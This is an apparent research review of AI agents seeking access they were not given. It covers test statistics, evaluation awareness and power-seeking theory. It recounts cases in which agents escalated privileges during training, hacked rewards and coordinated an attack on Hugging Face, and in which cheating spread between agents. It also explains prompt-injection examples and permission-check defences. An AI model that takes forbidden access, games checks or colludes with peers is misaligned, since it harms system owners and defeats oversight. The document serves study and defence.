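An agent that takes forbidden access once in 10,000 sessions would do it about 100 times in a million sessions. A test of 1,700 runs would have about an 84% chance of missing this behavior entirely. A tester would need around 30,000 runs with no forbidden access to rule out a rate that high.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is hard to achieve. Siren's scenarios are variations on 26 sandboxes, with about 65 scenarios for each. If a model that passes one scenario nearly always passes the others in the same sandbox, the test provides much less information than its size suggests. In the extreme case, where each sandbox counts as a single run, a result with no failures would only put the failure rate below about 11%. The correct upper bound lies somewhere between that and 1 in 570.

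Real incidents cluster as well. Of the six runs in Anthropic's July count, four involved the same model breaking into the same company. OpenAI's agents were even less independent, because they shared working credentials on their message board. In a system like that, a rate per run is a poor measure of the danger, because the first success may be rare but makes success more likely for every agent that follows.

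Small samples give imprecise rates even when events are common. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 35%. In a test of this size, another model's rate would have to be much higher or lower than Mythos 5's for anyone to be confident that the two differ.

The upper limit on the true rate must also be raised if reviewers miss some cases. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. This correction matters in practice because one of Anthropic's monitors missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions.

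The denominator of an incident rate should also include only transcripts in which the agent had an opportunity to cause an incident. About 98% of the 481 million transcripts searched for Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) showed no sign of internet access, and an agent without a route to an outside system could not have broken into one. Applying the rule of three to all 481 million would put the rate of further incidents below one in 160 million, which would be misleadingly low.

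Siren goes to the other extreme by giving the agent an opportunity every time. To get from its results to a rate in ordinary use, one has to multiply:

rate per session = share of sessions with an opportunity × share of opportunities the agent takes

Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 1,000 has an open boundary with something useful behind it. A million sessions would then contain 1,000 opportunities for misuse. A model that misused 25.8% of them, as Mythos 5 did in Siren, would cause 258 incidents, and one that misused 1.6% would cause 16. Siren estimates only the misuse rate, and only for bait chosen to be tempting. There is no published estimate of how often sessions contain such opportunities. That frequency depends on how carefully an organisation stores its keys and configures its sandboxes, and it is the factor the organisation can do most about.

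### When the model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. But a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in the transcripts of its automated behavioural audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, the highest share among Anthropic's recent models. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

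cheema complains that the system card gives little information about what effect the awareness had. A score of 6 means the awareness was linked to a choice, but it doesn't show whether that choice was better or worse than the one the model would have made without it. The 43% also comes from a different set of tests, so nobody can use it to correct Siren's results.

According to Slashdot, O'Rahilly told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If that holds for Siren, its rates overstate how often the same models would take the same opportunity in production.

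OpenAI's researchers found a gap in the same direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in evaluations with comparable decisions in production, on long tasks where the agents ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. peralice found that Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in one tempting environment fell from 34% to 7% after one line was added describing the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1,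 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it bears directly on Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards.

Hsu and Arnesen's other finding may explain much of the conflict. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation produced no significant change, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Naming the correct objective moved performance in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one. The gap between evaluation and production was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

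On this account, a model that believes a scenario is a test of technical skill may go further than it would in real work, because it thinks nothing is at stake and only the result counts. This resembles what Mythos 5 did when it decided that the internet was a simulation. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to be careful. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed both that the scenario was a test and that the test was about behaviour.

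This makes Siren's most encouraging result, the 68–96% reduction, harder to interpret. Six rules about the boundary of a sandbox are a strong hint about what the testers want to know. Some of the reduction could come from models that guessed the objective, and that part might shrink in production, where the same rules would be routine text. The models may instead have followed the rules because they were clear instructions, which they would also do in production. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how models respond to the rules in Siren and in real sessions.

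Removing every detail that could reveal a sandbox as a test may not make the test harder to recognise, because an empty environment can itself be a sign of a test, as UK AISI points out.

Another approach is to build tests from real usage. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, takes production conversations from a recent model, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each and has the new model continue from there. Because the conversations come from real use, they look realistic and cover what people actually ask for. However, the arithmetic above limits the method's use for measuring unauthorised access. If few real sessions contain an unenforced access limit or an exposed credential, a tester needs an enormous number of sessions to find even a few hundred in which the model could take access it was not given.

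## Why agents seek more access: power-seeking arguments and training

Siren's rates measure how often a model takes access it was not given, but they don't explain why. One explanation is that extra access is useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to seek it whatever its task. Another is that developers have accidentally trained their models to look for it. Both may be true, but they lead to different predictions about which agents will seek extra access and what would make them stop.

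### More access helps with most goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, keeps its goal, and gains resources and information. Bostrom called such means convergent because having them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and in many situations. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers who have different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel.

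The argument applies even if the agent is not malicious and does not enjoy having power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) suggests that most of the proposed means are forms of power because each increases what an agent can do. For an agent on a computer network, examples include credentials and permissions.

### The power theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. It models the world as a set of states and actions that move the agent between them. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

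A state has more power if an agent starting there could do well at a wider range of goals. Formally:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

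Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to outcome A, and right leads to a junction where it can choose B, C or D. Once it reaches an outcome, it stays there. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the rewards of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, and ties have probability zero. Going left is optimal only if A is the best of the four, so

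P(right is optimal) = 3/4

If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n outcomes has an average reward of n/(n + 1). So A has a POWER of 1/2, and the junction has 3/4.

The theorem does not depend on random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward on the right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then under certain conditions at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other.

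Shutdown leaves an agent very few options. Turner and colleagues show that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by avoiding a shutdown state it can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

### The same example with a credential

Suppose an agent cannot finish its task with its current access and can only report that it is stuck. With another credential, it could instead repair a service, copy a database or change a configuration. If each outcome's value is random, as in the example above, the best of these four outcomes requires the credential with probability 3/4.

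The agent could still report that it is stuck after taking the credential. So if taking it has no downside, doing so is better for three-quarters of goals and makes no difference for the rest. More generally, if an agent has k possible outcomes and a credential adds m more, the best outcome needs the credential with probability m/(k + m). An administrator credential can add so many outcomes that this probability is close to 1.

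These probabilities depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. If the agent can report in three ways that differ in value, it has three outcomes without the credential and three more with it, and the probability falls to 1/2. The example shows why extra options tend to be useful, but it is not a basis for predicting how often real agents will take a credential.

### Objections to the argument

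Trained models do not have randomly drawn goals, because developers choose the tasks and the rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but thinks it reasonable to expect a system trained for a particular task to want to do that task.

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise objects that, in many statements of the argument, proponents show that power would help agents achieve their goals and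 then assume that agents will pursue it.

In the earlier example, suppose the rewards are drawn uniformly at random, an attempt to go right succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Going right is worth trying only if p times the best reward on the right is greater than the reward on the left. This happens with probability 3p/4, so if the chance of success is below two-thirds, most random goals favour going left.

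Gallow finds little support for most of Bostrom's list, even when agents' desires are random. Rational agents do tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, and give them more choices later. But Gallow argues that a tendency to keep choices open is different from a tendency to gather resources or stay alive, although these can coincide in particular decisions. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin criticises the argument on other grounds, asking what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

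Tarsney is more sympathetic and finds some truth in the idea that agents with most goals would benefit from power. But using this idea to predict what an agent will do requires knowing which option gives it more power, and Tarsney proves that this is often impossible to know without knowing the agent's goals. For example, one key might open a payroll database and another a code repository. Neither key gives more power in general, so the argument can't be used to predict which one an agent would take. Tarsney expects the argument to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An administrator key comes close to giving such power within a single computer system, because its holder may be able to give itself access to both the database and the repository.

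### How far the replies go

The theorem applies to optimal policies in small, fully observable worlds, and trained models are not optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result about gaining power to nearly optimal policies. This makes the result more relevant to trained models if training brings them close to optimal behaviour, but it does not show that they have goals of the kind the theorem assumes.

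A better reply to the point about random goals is that developers cannot easily tell which goals training has produced. Tarsney explains that the argument requires only a weaker claim: if agents tend to seek power by default, developers cannot be very confident before deployment that they have removed the tendency. Tarsney is unsure whether this will be hard, and mentions the view that agents built on language models may be easier to align than agents trained purely by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

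Gallow's point about costs is good, but it applies less to credentials than to fortunes. An agent can often use a key it has found with almost no effort, and it may lose only a moment if a login fails. Most of the recorded actions against Hugging Face failed, yet the agents kept going. A credential is also unusually close to what Gallow accepts rational agents favour, because it mainly adds choices for later.

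Gallow also observes that the downsides of gaining access depend on what an agent wants, so they can't be assumed to be small for every agent. For a model that strongly dislikes exceeding its authority, taking even an unguarded key has a large downside. Training a model to respect boundaries can therefore change what it does without making the key any less useful.

### From seeking power to catastrophe

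The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued in 2022 that power is so useful for achieving objectives that an agent behaving in unintended ways will generally have an incentive to gain and keep it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* sets out the later steps of arguments like Carlsmith's: some misaligned systems (those with goals their developers did not intend) will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact, they will succeed in disempowering humanity, and this will be an existential catastrophe.

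Someone could accept any of these steps and reject the next. An agent might seek power but fail because people stop it, or gain a great deal of power without disempowering everyone. Tarsney describes three ways a superhuman agent's pursuit of power might be catastrophic. Losing control could itself be terrible for humanity, the agent could use its power for a harmful goal, or it could harm people to get that power.

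The incidents of 2026 are mainly evidence about whether agents seek power at all. Agents took control of servers and accounts that nobody had given them, but for narrow purposes such as learning how a test was scored, and companies managed to shut them out. Still, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) treats the incident as a close match for what people worried about AI had predicted. The incident does match those predictions, but another explanation predicts much of the same behaviour.

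### What OpenAI's training rewarded

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning makes any behavior that earned a reward more likely to recur, including shortcuts the grader did not detect. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes two cases from the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident.

In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a weakness that let it write files where the hidden copy was stored. It used this to reach the original, copied it into its answer, and received a positive reward.

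In the other, an agent had to publish a post on a test social media site that showed a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser was running with administrator rights. It used them to edit the machine's permission settings and make itself an administrator, then changed the time. This too earned a reward. The agent escalated its privileges by editing the settings that limited it, during a task that had nothing to do with security.

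Neither agent needed a general desire for power. The post, in particular, required something the agent's tools could not do, and more authority was a way to do it. But training that rewards such episodes may teach agents more generally to look for weaknesses in their environment when their normal tools don't work.

OpenAI searched the agents' written reasoning from past training for similar behaviour. Agents probed infrastructure outside the task more often over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. They did this especially often when tools or internet access were missing or broken. Cheating also increased, although most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that at this scale it is hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. It is also hard to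 tell an agent never to take shortcuts, because developers often want it to find efficient ones.

This is good evidence that the behaviour arose during training, but weaker evidence that rewards caused the increase. The model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable agent would find more weaknesses even if it were no more willing to look for them. OpenAI did not report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the rewarded shortcuts. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the account relies on OpenAI's own review.

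### Impossible tasks

The cyber test that led to the incident contained many tasks of the kind that had encouraged probing in training. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

Some of this difference comes from how long agents work. An agent that solves its task can submit its answer and stop, while one with an impossible task may keep working until it uses up its budget. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. But being stuck also gave agents a reason to try other approaches. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually turned to the package service to cheat after receiving an impossible task.

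More than 198 of the tasks may be impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the weakness named in the task. An agent might still get the right answer to one of these tasks by another route, which would remove the task from OpenAI's count.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Attacks on infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer under OpenAI's production instructions and harness. A tendency that varies this much with context looks more like a learned response to particular conditions than a fixed drive to gain power, though the model could still have a goal that it pursues only when conditions allow.

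### Agents that gathered access for the group

Simple versions of either explanation don't easily account for what happened on the message board. After an agent showed that a malicious dataset could expose Hugging Face's secrets, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons for joining given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each.

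| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

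The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, many agents sought access before they had a specific use for it. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted something close to this, since general-purpose access may help with needs that have not arisen yet.

Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to help the group. A few arranged for details about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when the information could no longer help them. Others volunteered for experiments that could permanently break the program they had to attack. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the results would help hundreds of others. The first agent decided to go ahead.

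Many of the agents that volunteered had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or had seen an answer obtained by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would therefore fail them. But agents with large remaining budgets also took part, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

Instrumental convergence can explain the agents' unauthorised communication with one another if they valued one another's success or thought of themselves as sharing one goal. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and thinks they generalised from this to improvised channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

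Agents also treated other agents' behaviour as a reason to continue. One recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, directly tested the influence of other agents. In 17 preregistered experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

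In an experiment by Vaid, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read a record of one another's earlier submissions. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Agents also cheated when they had no example to follow. In the teams' first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced much of this to a sentence in the agents' instructions that said code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence suggested that only the result mattered, though it did not permit cheating.

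An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and that a cheat also gives them a working method to copy even if the record marks it as rejected. Both explanations seem to matter, because agents copied a cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, but many still copied it when the record did not.

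The cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the effect nearly disappeared, with 39% cheating compared with 32%.

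In networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three more rounds, the overall share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%, but it stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked less well after a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat had this label, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

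These results make the July message board less surprising. Agents could find working methods there, see that others were using them, and read messages from coordinating agents that gave a kind of approval. However, Vaid's agents broke a rule about code and did not have to take a credential or enter anyone else's system. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect may therefore be much larger or smaller for unauthorised access.

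Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests and reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. But it cheated in the Goodhart Labs benchmark, so its resistance in Vaid's tests may not extend to other kinds of task.

### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations overlap most clearly in predicting that agents will seek more access when they are stuck. If access is useful for reaching a goal, it is most useful to an agent that cannot finish without it. Agents that training has rewarded for working around missing tools should also do so most often when tools are missing. Impossible tasks therefore cannot show which explanation is right, and other observations distinguish between them better.

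| Observation | If agents seek access because it is useful | If training taught them to seek it |
|---|---|---|
| Probing increased during training | Expected if the model became better at finding useful access | Expected if shortcuts earned rewards |
| Models of similar ability behave differently | Requires differences in their goals or in what they count as a cost | Expected if their training differed |
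| Agents gather access with no clear use for it | Expected when the access is cheap | Expected if training rewarded open-ended probing |
| Agents risk their own tasks for others | Requires a shared goal or concern for others | Expected if training for teamwork generalised |
| Agents copy others' rule-breaking | Expected if the example reveals a useful method | Requires training that made agents follow their peers |

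Differences between models are the best evidence that training matters. In Siren, Mythos 5.2 misused outside material far less often than the older Mythos 5. If capability alone drove this misuse, the later model would probably have done it more often. But this result is not evidence against instrumental convergence as Tarsney presents it, because a default tendency can exist even if training can suppress it.

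Siren reports that deadlines and warnings about failure had little effect. This is slight evidence against the idea that agents carefully weigh risks and benefits, because an agent that did so should reach outside its sandbox more often when failure has worse consequences. But the models may have already given the task so much weight that a deadline added little.

Effective prevention depends on which cause contributes more. If agents seek access mainly because training rewarded shortcuts, repairing broken training tasks and penalising unauthorised access should make the behaviour much rarer. If they seek it mainly because access is useful for many goals, developers may have to suppress the behaviour again in each new model, and it may return in situations that training did not cover.

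The most informative experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on the original tasks and one with the faulty tasks repaired or removed. If the copies became equally capable but only the first learned to probe its surroundings, the shortcuts in the faulty tasks would be the likely cause. If both learned to probe, that would support the explanation that agents seek access because it is useful.

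A simpler test would give agents tasks they can already finish and leave an unnecessary administrator key nearby. If an agent took the key, that would suggest it either values access for later use or has a habit of collecting it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying whether the key could help with later work, since an agent planning ahead should stop taking it if its job ends with the current task. They could also run the test with and without a record of other agents taking the key to measure how much that example influences the behaviour.

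## Permission checks made outside the model

If ordinary software outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead, a forbidden call fails whatever led the model to make it. Developers can therefore stop a particular attempt to gain access without settling why agents seek it. Security engineers worked out the requirements for such software long before anyone built a language model.

### The reference monitor

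In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not stop a legitimate user from writing a program to take control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

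Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch it off. The system must invoke it on every access. Any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security machinery, so the other two requirements apply to that program as well. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case.

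A Honeywell computer of the time met none of these. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own part of memory, but a program that needed to read or write data called the operating system, most of which ran with that protection suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken its defences several times.

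A language model cannot serve as the monitor for an agent. Text that it reads can change its behaviour, so an attacker can tamper with it by sending an email. Nobody can test it completely, either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, and that attackers can search efficiently for inputs that work. The model can propose actions, but a simpler mechanism has to decide whether to allow them.

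Anderson's monitor depends on other protections to identify users correctly and keep communications secure. An agent that logs in with somebody else's key passes every check that person would pass.

### One tool call, step by step

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for tool calls and illustrates it with an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The task is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the model follows it.

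At this point the model has only proposed a call to the email tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the contents of the inbox as the text. Before the call runs, Progent checks the tool's name and actual arguments rather than relying on the model's account of the call's purpose, which could be wrong. It then applies the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid a call and then those that allow one.

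The current policy lets the agent read the 20 latest emails and send Slack messages to the user. The policy has no rule for sending email, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of its task, so it can continue and post the summary. A rule can also end the run after a blocked call or let the user decide what to do.

The model may behave differently each time, but the check does not. The same call under the same policy always gets the same answer.

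### Why the check needs outside information

A filter given only the model's input cannot check permissions reliably. If an attacker's document has exactly the same words as an authorised colleague's, a deterministic filter must allow both or refuse both.

Adding randomness doesn't help. If the filter allows the requested action with probability p, it does so whether the attacker or the colleague wrote the request. It wrongly allows the attacker's request with probability p and wrongly refuses the colleague's with probability 1 − p, so reducing one error rate increases the other by the same amount.

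Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use the deterministic case to justify Conflux, their system for checking agents' actions. They conclude that no such filter can guarantee that an unauthorised action never goes ahead. A rule that refuses everything does guarantee this, so the argument excludes only a filter that stops every unauthorised action and still lets the authorised ones through.

Real attackers often write text that looks different from a colleague's, and a filter may catch most of it. But a guarantee that covers the worst case has to use facts from outside the model, such as who wrote the document and what that person is allowed to do.

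Permissions alone are not enough to run an agent, because two actions may both be authorised when only one does what the user wants. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore let the model choose the action and use a check outside the model only to decide whether that action is allowed.

### Intersecting permissions

Conflux keeps a list of every principal whose information reached an action, either because the agent read it earlier in the run or because it supplied one of the action's arguments. The action may go ahead only if every principal on the list currently has permission for it. If X is the list and P(u, a) means that principal u may perform action a, the permitted actions are

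Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) for every u in X}

This is the intersection of everyone's permissions. When Ava's agent updates the customer record with the status from Ben's report, the intersection includes Ben's permissions, even though his report supplies only a value and doesn't determine the tool or the record. Suppose Ava and Ben have the following permissions:

| | Update customer records | Issue refunds | Edit engineering tickets |
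|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent, having read only Ava's request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent, having also read Ben's report | Yes | No | No |

The update goes ahead. If Ben's report also contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, the agent could not follow it, even though Ava could issue the refund herself. This protection doesn't require Conflux to detect that the instruction is an attack. The drawback is that if Ben had no right to update customer records, Conflux would refuse the update even if his status report was accurate.

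Each new principal can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so the order of work matters. If Ava also wants a refund, the agent should issue it before opening Ben's report, or read the report in a separate branch of the run. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. This doesn't help when a single action needs information from two people and one of them lacks permission for that action.

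### Five assumptions

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action escalates privilege, in their principal-based sense, if five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Every action with an outside effect goes through the check | The agent acts by a route that nobody checks |
| The records include everyone whose information influenced the action | An outsider missing from the records steers an action that the outsider may not take |
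| The software applies the intersection rule correctly | The proof covers the rule, so a faulty program can allow what the rule forbids |
| The action that runs is the one that passed the check, under permissions that are still current | Arguments change after the check, or the agent uses a permission that somebody has just withdrawn |
| The list of principals is known and not empty | The check has no basis. "Everyone on the list has permission" is even true of an empty list, so every action would pass |

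Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that the second assumption is the hardest to meet. The records have to cover even a relay that only chooses which messages to pass on. A cautious organisation could list everyone who might have written a document, but in a set of 351 artificial cases without a language model, this led to wrong refusals for 35 of the 208 tasks that an agent could have completed safely. Exact records led to none. Checking only the person who made the request let through all 48 cases designed to exploit that shortcut.

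To meet the fourth assumption, Conflux issues a certificate for each approved action and checks it again just before the action runs. This check catches a changed argument or an outdated permission, but it would not stop a compromised program that could rewrite both the action and its certificate.

The theorem does not cover usefulness, so a system that refused every request would satisfy it. It also does not cover messages, which Conflux treats as a question of disclosure, or cases where one principal lends authority to another.

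Tests so far have provided little evidence about how well Conflux works. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. The benchmark also includes 35 attack goals that an outsider tries to achieve through text the agent reads. Their runs used only actions that read data, so they don't show whether Conflux stops harmful changes or how much legitimate work it would block.

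### What three tested systems check

SEAgent, Progent and CaMeL have stronger test results, and each bases its decisions on different information.

SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, checks the path that information takes. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which every program is subject to fixed rules that it cannot change. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether it is personal. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of who passed information to whom, and its policies forbid certain paths through the graph. One policy blocks any path, however long, from an unverified agent to a tool above the lowest sensitivity. In the smart-lock attack, this policy catches the search agent's message even though a trusted agent makes the final call. SEAgent allows anything that no policy matches,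 whereas Progent blocks it.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work between two models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains. The first sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program containing every tool call the task may need. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program without showing the second model's answers to the first. It also tracks where each value came from, so it can check the origin of a tool call's arguments against a policy. An instruction hidden in an email can alter a value or decide which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step to the program.

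This protection can fail when several such agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator's plan didn't change, but it pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner added the email to its plan. All three agents were running CaMeL correctly. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

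Both systems also show how hard Anderson's requirements are to meet. Users can run Progent as a separate program between an agent and its tools, but it then misses tools built into the agent, and covering those requires changing the agent's code. CaMeL's interpreter is part of the security machinery, so it needs to be simple enough to verify. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, which is difficult to analyse, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that when untrusted data decides which branch of a plan runs, the interpreter can lose track of that influence and wrongly leave a value labelled as trusted.

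### Who writes the policy

Someone has to write down what the agent may do before any of these systems can check its actions, and the right permissions change with each request.

Conflux uses an organisation's existing permissions instead of new rules. It also inherits their faults, and one common fault is that accounts have far more permissions than they use. CaMeL's developers have to write its policies as code. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any policies because the results would have depended on an arbitrary selection. Ji and colleagues wrote four policies for SEAgent. A language model then labelled the tools in their tests, and people corrected the labels. A user who gets a warning from SEAgent can permanently allow the pattern that triggered it, which adds a rule ahead of the existing ones.

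Progent has a language model write the policy. The model bases the first version only on the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. In the example of Alice's email, this version allows a search for that one email. The to-do list then shows that the task also needs Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy.

An attacker's text could prompt the same kind of proposal. Progent therefore passes every new policy to a solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether

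A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where P′ is the proposed replacement. If so, the new policy only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it would allow something new and needs approval. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo did. The approver can be a person or a fixed setting that accepts or refuses every expansion.

Most of the protection came from the first policy. With no defence, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. A fixed first policy reduced this to 2.5%, and allowing automatically approved updates reduced it to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would always reject an attacker's address.

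That result suggests models can write good policies when the user's request is clear. They do worse when the tools are misleading. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Their handwritten rules stopped all the attacks, but an organisation would need to know which tools to trust before it could write such rules.

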